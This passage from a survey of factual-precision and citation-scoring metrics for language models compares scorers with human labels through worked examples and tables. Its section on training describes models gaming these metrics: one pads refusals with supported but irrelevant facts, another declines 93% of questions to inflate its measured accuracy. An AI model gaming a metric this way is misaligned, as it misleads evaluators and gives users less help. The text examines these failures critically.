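The comparison is somewhat unfair to FActScore because the annotators could accept evidence from anywhere, while FActScore is supposed to reject facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. SAFE and BAFE are both meant to do what the annotators did, so the difference between them is more informative, although BAFE's own developers reported it.

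SAFE's extra searches seem to bring little benefit. Zhao and colleagues found that many returned duplicates, and Google's short excerpts often lacked context or misled the judge. *VERISCORE* adds that SAFE's developers tested it only on FActScore's biographies, even though they intended it for other subjects. Both papers also criticize the relevance check because it takes time and sometimes removes facts that belong in the score.

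A broader knowledge source, such as the web, supports more true facts but may also support more false ones, a risk that neither paper emphasizes. For example, a search for the Veldon Bridge's length might return the travel blog, and SAFE could then accept the figure of 400 metres.

### Rewarding answers that supply enough facts

Because precision ignores omissions, an answer that gave only the bridge's opening date would beat the fuller answer by 1.00 to 0.67. SAFE's developers therefore proposed F1@K, which combines precision with a simple form of recall. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. If an answer has S supported facts out of N:

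precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose K is 8. The Veldon Bridge answer has four supported facts, so its recall is 4/8, or 0.50:

F1@8 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

The one-fact answer has perfect precision but a recall of 1/8, so its F1@8 is 0.22. The fuller answer now scores higher, as most users would probably want.

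This is a crude kind of recall, because any supported fact counts. Eight trivial facts about the bridge would give full recall even if they didn't answer the user's question. The result also depends heavily on K. If K were 4, the Veldon Bridge answer would have full recall and an F1 of 0.80.

*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of facts that the tested models produce for each type of prompt. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it makes a model's score depend on the other models tested. A model that answers briefly and accurately loses points if the others write at length. The newer of two GPT-3.5 versions wrote about 9 sentences per response and averaged 43.5, while the older one wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. *VERISCORE* attributes the newer version's low score to its shorter responses.

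### Sentences with nothing to check

FActScore and SAFE try to verify everything in an answer, which works for biographies but not for advice, jokes or stories. When *VERISCORE* applied SAFE's method to other kinds of text, the method extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as facts to verify. It is pointless to search for evidence of the first, and counting the second as a success raises the model's score for a trivial statement.

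VeriScore, the metric proposed in that paper, extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results.

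In a test on 15 texts from each of eight datasets, three annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. They were asked to favor lists with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, so it was likely to win, though perhaps not by so much. The number of claims also varied sensibly with the type of text, from 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of nonfiction books to 0.03 in its short stories.

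A search can't always settle even well-chosen claims. Annotators checked 320 claims against the search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore merges the last two groups into "unsupported". Its precision is therefore a poor guide to how often a model is wrong, because the search left most of the rejected claims unresolved. One unresolved claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results discussed stuffed tigers and the Meiji era only separately.

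Models' rankings also varied with the type of prompt, so a good score on biographies is weak evidence that a model answers history questions accurately. Among the 16 models from 2023 and 2024 tested in the paper, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 66.5.

Running VeriScore on commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 GPT-4o responses, so its developers trained two small open models to do the extraction and verification. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster metric that uses the same definition of a verifiable claim.

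### Replacing the closed models

The original FActScore uses InstructGPT to split the text into facts and either ChatGPT or an early LLaMA model to judge them. Companies retire or change commercial models, and the original LLaMA weights are now hard to obtain, so other researchers can't easily repeat the published measurements. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rewrites the code to work with any model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models.

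Lage and Ostermann tested four open models on the annotated biographies from 2023. As a judge, Gemma came closest to the human scores overall, with errors of 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points on the three systems. Olmo was good at splitting sentences but a poor judge, overestimating the scores by 11 to 25 points. They therefore used Olmo for splitting and Gemma for judging, and scored ten of the models that Min and colleagues had tested.

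| Model | FActScore, ChatGPT as judge | FActScore, LLaMA with second check | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |

OpenFActScore's results had a correlation above 0.99 with those of both original versions. It ranked all ten models in the same order as the version with ChatGPT as the judge, and its ranking differed from the LLaMA version's only in the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But GPT-4's biographies score 73, 60 or 50 depending on the software, so an absolute FActScore means little unless the evaluator names the models used to compute it. Comparing a new model's OpenFActScore with an older model's published FActScore would make the new model look much worse than it is.

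### Sources that disagree

Web search makes it harder to assume that the knowledge source is consistent. FActScore gives the judge no rule for weighing conflicting results, such as the two figures for the Veldon Bridge's length. VeriScore treats a claim as inconclusive if one result supports it and another contradicts it, regardless of how reliable each result is.

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses probability to weigh conflicting passages. Every fact starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage starts with a higher one, such as 0.99. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage entails or contradicts the fact.

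In one of their examples, a passage entails the fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. FactReasoner calculates one weight for the fact being true and another for its being false:

weight if true = 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.086

weight if false = (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.185

The terms with 0.01 allow for the possibility that a passage is wrong, in which case it is not evidence for or against the fact. The probability that the fact is true is 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.185), or 0.32. FactReasoner counts a fact as supported only if this probability exceeds 0.5, so it does not count this one. If a third passage contradicts the unfavorable one, the probability rises to 0.59 and FactReasoner counts the fact as supported.

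The same calculation applies to the bridge's length. Suppose the blog entails 400 metres and the encyclopedia contradicts it, both with probability 0.95. If the evaluator trusts the two sources equally, the probability that the bridge is 400 metres long is exactly 0.5. Lowering the blog's initial probability from 0.99 to 0.6 reduces this to 0.13. The method can use information about the sources' reliability, but the evaluator has to provide it.

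Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from 2023, using passages from Wikipedia. Human labels put the average precision at 0.62. With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, the results were:

| Method | Estimated precision | F1 | Average error per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| VeriScore | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FactReasoner, each fact with its own passages | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
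| FactReasoner, each fact with all passages | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages with each other | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The best versions of the method clearly beat FActScore. The improvement came from comparing every fact with the passages retrieved for all the others, since a passage found for one fact often settles another. A version that also used probabilities but compared each fact only with its own passages did worse than FActScore on average error. Checking passages against each other added nothing, because most of the related passages agreed, so better handling of conflict probably doesn't explain the improvement. Wikipedia biographies contain too few conflicts to test how well the method handles them, which is its main purpose.

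FactReasoner is slower than prompt-based metrics because its better versions need a judgment for every fact-passage pair, while a prompt-based metric needs roughly one per fact. On history questions, which had no human labels, its scores were similar to those of the other methods.

### Training models to score higher

Developers now use factual precision metrics to train models as well as to test them. In one comparison in *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with VeriScore as a reward. The average score rose by 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for two smaller Qwen3 models. Because VeriScore was also the test, even the gains show only that the models got better at what VeriScore measures.

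In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues independently tested five training methods whose developers had presented them as improving factuality. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on biographies, factual instructions and two sets of short questions.

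The table gives VeriScore results for the biographies, with K set to 20. The last two columns exclude claims that another language model classified as irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
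| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it trained the model to answer in about three words. This problem is visible in F1@K but not in precision alone. FactGRPO's F1 of 0.342 is the only other statistically significant improvement after filtering, and it is small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO and FAITH lowered accuracy by 18 and 25 points.

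These results don't prove that the methods can't work, because Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a small model and often for less time than its developers had. They gave FactGRPO, for example, about a tenth of its published amount of training. But when they analyzed the rewards, they found problems that more training might make worse.

FactGRPO rewards supported claims and adds only a small bonus for relevance. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The response scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. About 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. Such claims appeared in roughly two-fifths of the long responses from every model except FAITH. This is a good argument for restoring some form of SAFE's relevance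 check, which VeriScore and BAFE dropped.

A metric that ignores refusals, as FActScore does, can make a model look more accurate even when it gives fewer correct answers. In KnowRL's test of its own model on 500 short questions, training appeared to raise accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7% of the questions answered. But the model declined to answer 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

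Amatya and colleagues also found that metric settings affected scores more than the training method did. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the original model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored below the original model, now scored above it. Repeating a measurement also introduced noise, as two runs of VeriScore extracted identical claims from fewer than half of the responses.

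Two of the researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates how many claims have support, although it also gives credit for irrelevant claims.

Whether a method appears to work can depend on the choice of K. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the original model's F1 on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331 for the same text. FactGRPO's only significant gain, of 0.017, depended on a K of 20. When Amatya and colleagues added another model's responses to the pool, the median rose to 23 and the gain was no longer significant.

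## What counts as one claim

Citation scores usually apply to whole sentences, while factual precision metrics apply to atomic facts. Suppose a sentence contains ten details and one is unsupported. Scored as a sentence, it gets 0, because a single unsupported detail is enough to fail it. Scored as ten atomic facts, it gets 0.9. The sentence score measures how often a reader can rely on everything in a sentence, and the fact score measures how often a reader can rely on a single detail.

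Against the encyclopedia, the Veldon Bridge answer scores 3/5, or 0.60, by sentence and 4/6, or 0.67, by fact. The gap is small because only S1 contains more than one fact. Real biographies have more facts per sentence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and used a language model to compare both the claims and the sentences with Wikipedia.

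| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Llama 4 | 68.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% |

The two Gemini models swap ranks depending on whether claims or sentences are scored, though the differences are tiny. Sentences in the study averaged about five claims each. If errors were spread at random, only about 20% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's five-claim sentences would be fully correct (0.723 to the fifth power), so its errors probably cluster in certain sentences. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the researchers discarded subjective claims but kept every sentence.

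"One fact" has no fixed size. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a statement that a woman was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. This could count as one fact or as three (the medal, the event and the date). If only the date is wrong, the statement scores 0 out of 1 when counted as one fact, but 2 out of 3 when counted as three. The paper also cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9.

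### What splitting can lose

Splitting a sentence into claims can separate a pronoun from its referent. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) give an example in *CREDENCE*, which presents a method for splitting claims and repairing the results. They split a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize, and one of the resulting claims is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A scorer given only this claim can't identify who "he" is.

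Splitting can also detach a statement from the person who made it. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore's splitting prompt turned what some people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. Similarly, "The mayor said that the bridge was unsafe" could become "The bridge was unsafe", which needs different evidence.

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the causal link between them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, imagine a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and only the "because" is wrong, but neither claim includes it. CREDENCE's prompt builds in this error by instructing the model to turn "A because B" into A and B. In one of its examples, a website goes offline because a database crashed, and the resulting claims mention the crash and the outage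 but not that one caused the other.

The list of claims sometimes omits details from the original sentence. The claims produced with FActScore's prompt left out the "1,000" from a sentence about a period of 1,000 years. With CREDENCE's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept nearly all the names, dates and numbers in sentences from Wikipedia but only 84% of those in news text. If the list omits the one wrong detail in the ten-detail sentence, the sentence scores 9/9.

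Splitting can produce too many facts as well as too few. Suppose a splitter also extracted "The Veldon Bridge is a bridge" and "The Veldon Bridge has a length". The encyclopedia supports both, so the answer's score would rise from 4/6 to 6/8, or 0.75, although the reader would learn nothing new. *Core* (2024) found that popular metrics of this kind often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. Training a model to raise such a score could teach it to pad its answers.

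### Putting context back

The usual remedy for a lost referent is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, as SAFE and VeriScore do. Replacing "she" with a name may not be enough, because different people or places can share a name. The Cayman Islands and Malaysia each have a George Town, and a claim about the footballer Ann Jansson may match a source about another Ann Jansson. Adding details can resolve the ambiguity, but the source must then support those details too. Jansson's nationality, club and date of birth would identify her clearly, but few documents about her will include her date of birth.

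Gunjal and Durrett use the term "molecular fact" for a claim that meets two criteria:

- Decontextuality: read alone, the claim means what it meant in the answer, and it identifies people, places and events uniquely.
- Minimality: among the rewrites that achieve this, it is the one that the most documents support.

If M is the set of adequate rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite m, the best choice is:

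m* = the m in M with the largest |E(m)|

Nobody can count those documents, so the method approximates the choice with two prompts to GPT-4. The first has the model identify the claim's main subject and check its memory for others with the same name. If it finds any, it picks a trait that separates them, such as profession or birth year. The second prompt has the model rewrite the claim using that trait. "Charles Osgood" needs a descriptor, unlike "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". The method only works if the model has information about the namesakes, so it probably works worst for obscure people.

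To find out how often extra context does harm, Gunjal and Durrett used two prompts, SAFE's and a less restrictive one, to rewrite the atomic facts of 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. They then generated an article that supported the release date but not the description of the album as a compilation. A scorer should accept the original fact but may reject the rewritten one.

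An entailment-based scorer did this for 3.9% of the claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the looser one. The researchers checked these cases by hand and judged that the rewrite had added too much in 44% and 73% of them, respectively, or about 2% and 10% of all claims. The articles were written to expose the problem, so these rates measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how many would fail with ordinary sources.

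A scorer can avoid the dilemma by keeping the claim separate from its context. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out that a rewritten claim contains several facts, so it is unclear which one the scorer should verify. Their method checks the original small claim, using the added information only as context. In the Blackpink example, the scorer would use the title to identify the album but check only the release date. They also found that the choice of splitting, rewriting and checking strategy affects the factuality score.

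*Core* adds a step that selects which claims to count, which made several existing metrics less vulnerable to padding with repetitive and uninformative text. Automatically removing repeats can also remove distinct claims. CREDENCE treats two claims as duplicates if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.92, but "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can reach about 0.94 even though they state different facts.

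Fixing one problem with a list of claims can also reintroduce another. CREDENCE checks that each claim makes only one statement and that no names or numbers are missing, then fixes violations with rules and, if necessary, one more call to the model. In about 4% of cases on a set of social media sentences, the extra call made the splitting worse. In one case, while restoring missing details, the model merged separate claims about a vaccine's effect on symptoms and its trial with 3,200 volunteers back into one.

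Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent such losses. Before splitting a sentence, their model rewrites it to stand alone, then lists the relationships that the claims must preserve, including attribution, cause and negation.

### True facts in a false biography

Chiang and Lee argue that a paragraph can be true fact by fact and still be false as a whole. Their argument runs as follows:

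1. FActScore checks each fact independently and counts it as supported if anything in the knowledge source supports it.
2. Wikipedia has pages on two men named Dick Hanley. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other, who was involved in American football, died in 1970.
3. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13b-chat combined details of both men. Wikipedia supports every detail, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.
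4. Nothing in the text separates the two men, so a reader who has never heard of them will conclude that one man was born in 1936 and died in 1970.
5. No such Dick Hanley exists, so a biography with a perfect FActScore can mislead its readers.

Premise 1 fits FActScore's definition better than its original software. The software searched only one person's page, so it should have rejected the other man's details. Premise 1 does apply when a scorer searches all of Wikipedia or the web. Citation recall has the same weakness, because each sentence can cite the correct page for the man it describes.

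Premise 3 is also open to an objection that seems right. In context, "Hanley died in 1970" refers to the swimmer and is false. It becomes true only when splitting removes the context, so the biography never consisted only of true facts, and the problem is that splitting has again removed the referent. This explains why better rewriting could catch the Hanley error but not the Mount Fuji one, where both facts remain true however carefully a model rewrites them.

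Their metric, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. In the Hanley biography, all the facts fall into one group, so details of the other man now count as errors.

To measure the difference, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. Models wrote biographies from retrieved passages, which could be about more than one person with the same name. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

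| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It was good at copying sentences from the passages, which Wikipedia supports, but worse at distinguishing people who share a name. The gaps would be smaller for ordinary prompts, since every name in this test was ambiguous. These models also date from 2023. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly but gave Llama 86.4, missing nearly half of the gap that human annotators found.

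### Does splitting lead to better verdicts?

Scoring should be more accurate on small claims than on whole sentences, because a small claim needs less evidence and a scorer is less likely to overlook one wrong detail among several right ones. Bouchard and colleagues found some support for this when they tested methods that detect errors without a knowledge source, mostly by checking whether a model's other answers to the same prompt agree. The best method for each model and dataset had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on claims, while the highest AUROC in any test on sentences was 0.72.

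But the most carefully controlled comparison produced mixed results. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. Zhang compared four methods while keeping the judge, inputs and level of detail in the instructions the same. The judge either split the candidate into claims, split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, did both, or used a rubric to assess the candidate as a whole.

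Each of the three datasets had 400 candidate answers. The bad answers in TruthfulQA were mostly common misconceptions. In ASQA and QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers, the bad answers included only half of the correct ones. The table shows the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
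| Judge the candidate as a whole | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| Split the reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Split both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims, as FActScore does, was the worst method on ASQA and QAMPARI for every judge, because an incomplete answer can be correct in everything it includes, and a list of its claims doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of ASQA's incomplete answers as partial when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. Adding "completeness" to the instructions didn't close the gap between splitting the candidate and judging it whole.

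These results don't count against splitting as a way to measure factual precision, which ignores omissions by design. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ones as supported because they were factually correct. One gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but not the date it was passed. Splitting the candidate matched one or two more of these labels than judging it whole, for all three judges, and splitting the reference matched the fewest. Sixty labels from one person can't settle which method is more accurate, but they show that the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as an error.

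#### Fact-checking sets

Tran and colleagues tested splitting on five sets of claims that people had labeled true or false. A version of Qwen3-8B judged each claim, either whole or split, against retrieved evidence. The figures show the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | No splitting | FActScore's prompt | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
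| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

FActScore's prompt lowered accuracy on three sets, by almost 20 points on CovidFact, and raised it on two. CREDENCE was more accurate than no splitting on every set, but by only 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims are already simple.

The gains on SciFact may be large because splitting a claim helps the model catch a false detail among true ones. For example, two SciFact claims differ only in whether a gene variant delays or causes the degeneration of certain neurons, and both also contain two true details about the variant. The model accepted both claims when it judged each one whole. After splitting, it rejected the false detail and so reached the right verdict.

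That verdict depends on the rule for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts. *CREDENCE* gives two incompatible rules, a majority vote in one place and rejection of any claim with a refuted part in another. Under a majority vote, the false claim about neurons would still pass by two details to one. The stricter rule also produces more "false" verdicts, which helps on SciFact, where 124 of the 188 claims are false. Answering "false" every time would have been right 66% of the time, so the judge that scored whole claims, at 54%, was a weak baseline.

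#### Splitting only some sentences

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole unless its structure looks complicated. A model lists the entities in the sentence and links those that share a checkable relation. If all the entities are connected and none is more than three links from another, the judge assesses the sentence directly. Otherwise, it checks each linked pair with the full sentence as context. If the evidence doesn't settle some of the pairs, the system turns them into fuller claims and searches again.

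The researchers compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both could score, using GPT-4o mini. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, because the numbers of supported and unsupported sentences were unequal. With two labels, the methods were practically tied, at 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. With separate labels for refuted and unresolved sentences, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. ElementCheck also needed about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore. VeriScore may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to match its claims to sentences and counted a sentence as refuted if any matched claim was refuted.

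The evidence about which sentences need splitting is less convincing. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences for detailed checking but varied how they chose them. Choosing by the structure of the links gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% when choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random.

### Why the findings conflict

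Splitting a claim seems to help when the scorer needs to find one wrong detail among correct ones. It helps less, or does harm, when the claim is already simple, when the error is an omission or a false connection, or when the splitter produces too many pieces.

The number of facts a sentence is split into matters most when every fact must pass for the sentence to pass. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into two facts passes about 90% of the time, but one split into ten passes about 60% of the time.

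Magomere and colleagues used this all-must-pass rule to compare splitting prompts on single sentences from ChatGPT-written biographies. They used the same small Llama model to split the sentences and the same checker to verify the claims. FActScore's prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence and a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 2.9 claims and 82.3% for VeriScore's. VeriScore's prompt also omits unverifiable material, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

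FActScore reports the share of facts that are supported, so false rejections don't multiply in this way. A scorer that wrongly rejects 5% of true facts gives an entirely true answer about 0.95 on average, whether it contains two facts or ten. Poor results on fact-checking sets may therefore exaggerate how much fine splitting harms a factual precision score. Averaging doesn't help with a lost referent or a missing "because", since the scorer never checks the part of the answer that was false.

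## Agreement with human labels

To test an automatic scorer, researchers have people label whether each cited passage supports its claim, run the scorer on the same pairs and compare the verdicts. The result depends on which claims they collect, who labels them and which statistic they report, so the same scorer can look excellent in one paper and nearly useless in another.

### Who labels, and what they see

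Bohnet and colleagues trained raters through repeated practice with feedback, then took the majority vote of five raters on each answer. Yue and colleagues labelled their test answers themselves. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields, such as law, medicine and music. The experts wrote questions from their own work, then judged systems' answers sentence by sentence.

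A majority vote of five annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while a specialist can recognize support that a layperson would miss. But ExpertQA has only one expert's opinion on each answer. To check the labels, the researchers reviewed answers to 60 engineering questions and 60 medical questions, and agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most of the rated properties.

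Human labelers may also see more text than the scorer does, such as the whole cited page or the earlier parts of the answer. A scorer's judgment can then be correct for the text it was given but be marked wrong because it differs from the human label.

### Four statistics

In the earlier example of 100 claims, people found 20 unsupported. The scorer flagged 25 as unsupported, 15 of them correctly. The full results are:

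| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say supported | 70 | 10 |
| People say unsupported | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is the share of the scorer's verdicts that match the human labels, here 85 of 100, or 85%. It overstates how good a scorer is when one label dominates. A scorer that accepted everything would get 80% here, because 80 of the 100 human labels are "supported".

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 is 0.67 for unsupported claims and 0.90 for supported ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.79. The scorer that accepts everything gets 0.89 on supported claims and 0 on unsupported ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. Some papers report F1 for one label alone, which isn't comparable to macro-F1.

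Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People accept 80% of the claims and the scorer accepts 75%, so by chance they would both accept 60% and both reject 5%, agreeing on 65%. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. Kappa is 0 for a scorer that accepts every claim.

AUROC applies to scorers that return a number rather than a label. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a supported claim with an unsupported one, and the supported claim scores higher in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scorers, but a scorer with a perfect AUROC can still reject every claim if the evaluator sets the threshold too high.

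### Single claims and whole systems

All four statistics concern single claims. Developers often want to know something else, namely which of several systems cites better, and a scorer can answer that correctly while making many mistakes. In this invented example, a scorer judges 100 claims from each of three systems:

| System | Supported, according to people | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Supported, according to scorer | Accuracy | Kappa |
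|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 14 | 10 | 76 | 76% | 0.30 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 70% | 0.38 |
| C | 40 | 11 | 15 | 44 | 74% | 0.47 |

The scorer is wrong about roughly a quarter of the claims, but its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. Its totals rank the systems in the same order as the human totals, and the correlation between the two sets of totals is 1.

Something similar happened when Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS, the entailment-based scorer, with human ratings of 1,000 answers per system. Across systems, the correlation was 0.96. A selection of the scores shows how close they were:

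| System | AutoAIS | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best system that retrieves, then writes | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Best system that writes, then retrieves | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Writes, then uses a keyword search | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Model generates the web address itself | 41.5 | 46.0 |
| Lowest-rated system | 23.7 | 26.0 |

Across individual questions within one system, they found the correlation "much lower and more variable". They published no figure for it, but warned against reading much into single AutoAIS scores. In another experiment, they let AutoAIS choose the best of 50 passages for each answer. Human ratings rose by 5.9 points for the best retrieve-first system and 3.4 for the best write-first one, but were lower than the systems' AutoAIS scores would have predicted, because the passage AutoAIS scored highest was not always the one people preferred.

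Even the correlation of 0.96 needs careful interpretation, because the human scores ranged from 26 to 65.5, and systems that far apart are much easier to rank than two versions of one product. AutoAIS also exaggerated some gaps. The best system scored 24 points higher than the one with keyword search on AutoAIS, but 17 points higher with human raters.

### New Bing and the experts

Yue and colleagues tested scorers on 242 examples from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine in 2023. They wrote new queries in 12 subject areas and gave each example one of AttrScore's three labels. Some queries were about events after 2021, so that models could not rely on memorized answers. GPT-4 was the most accurate scorer, at about 85%, followed by a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model at 75% and ChatGPT at 55%.

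GPT-4 performed much worse on contradictory claims, with an F1 of 45%, than on attributable claims (87%) or extrapolatory ones (90%). It most often labeled contradictory claims as supported. In one case, the answer gave an average salary of $131,930 and the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 labeled the answer as supported, but the researchers did not. About 31% of its errors involved fine details such as numbers and dates, and another 14% involved symbolic comparisons such as "equal to" and "approximately equal to".

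The set is small, and GPT-4 was partly evaluating its own output because it also powered New Bing. ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 45% to 62% depending on whether the prompt described the task as attribution, entailment, fact-checking or summary checking, and it was lowest with the attribution prompt.

Malaviya and colleagues compared AutoAIS with experts' verdicts on answers that GPT-4 and Bing Chat gave to expert questions. Here precision is the share of claims accepted by AutoAIS that experts also considered fully supported, and recall is the share of all those fully supported claims that AutoAIS accepted.

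| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves from Google, then writes | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Retrieves from a stored copy of the web, then writes | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Writes, then retrieves from the stored copy | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Writes, then retrieves from Google | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| All systems | 0.88 | 0.38 |

When AutoAIS accepted a claim, experts usually agreed, but AutoAIS rejected most of the claims that experts accepted. Some rejections came from missing background knowledge. For example, one answer recommended calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, and its source recommended alkalis. AutoAIS did not recognize calcium carbonate as an alkali, as a chemist would. Other rejections involved sentences that combined several sources.

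These mistakes don't cancel out as they did in *Attributed Question Answering*. AutoAIS accepted 74% of the good citations from one of the two Google-based systems and 17% of those from the other, so comparing them by its scores would greatly exaggerate the difference. A high correlation with human labels on short answers from Wikipedia evidently doesn't guarantee a fair ranking of systems on long technical answers.

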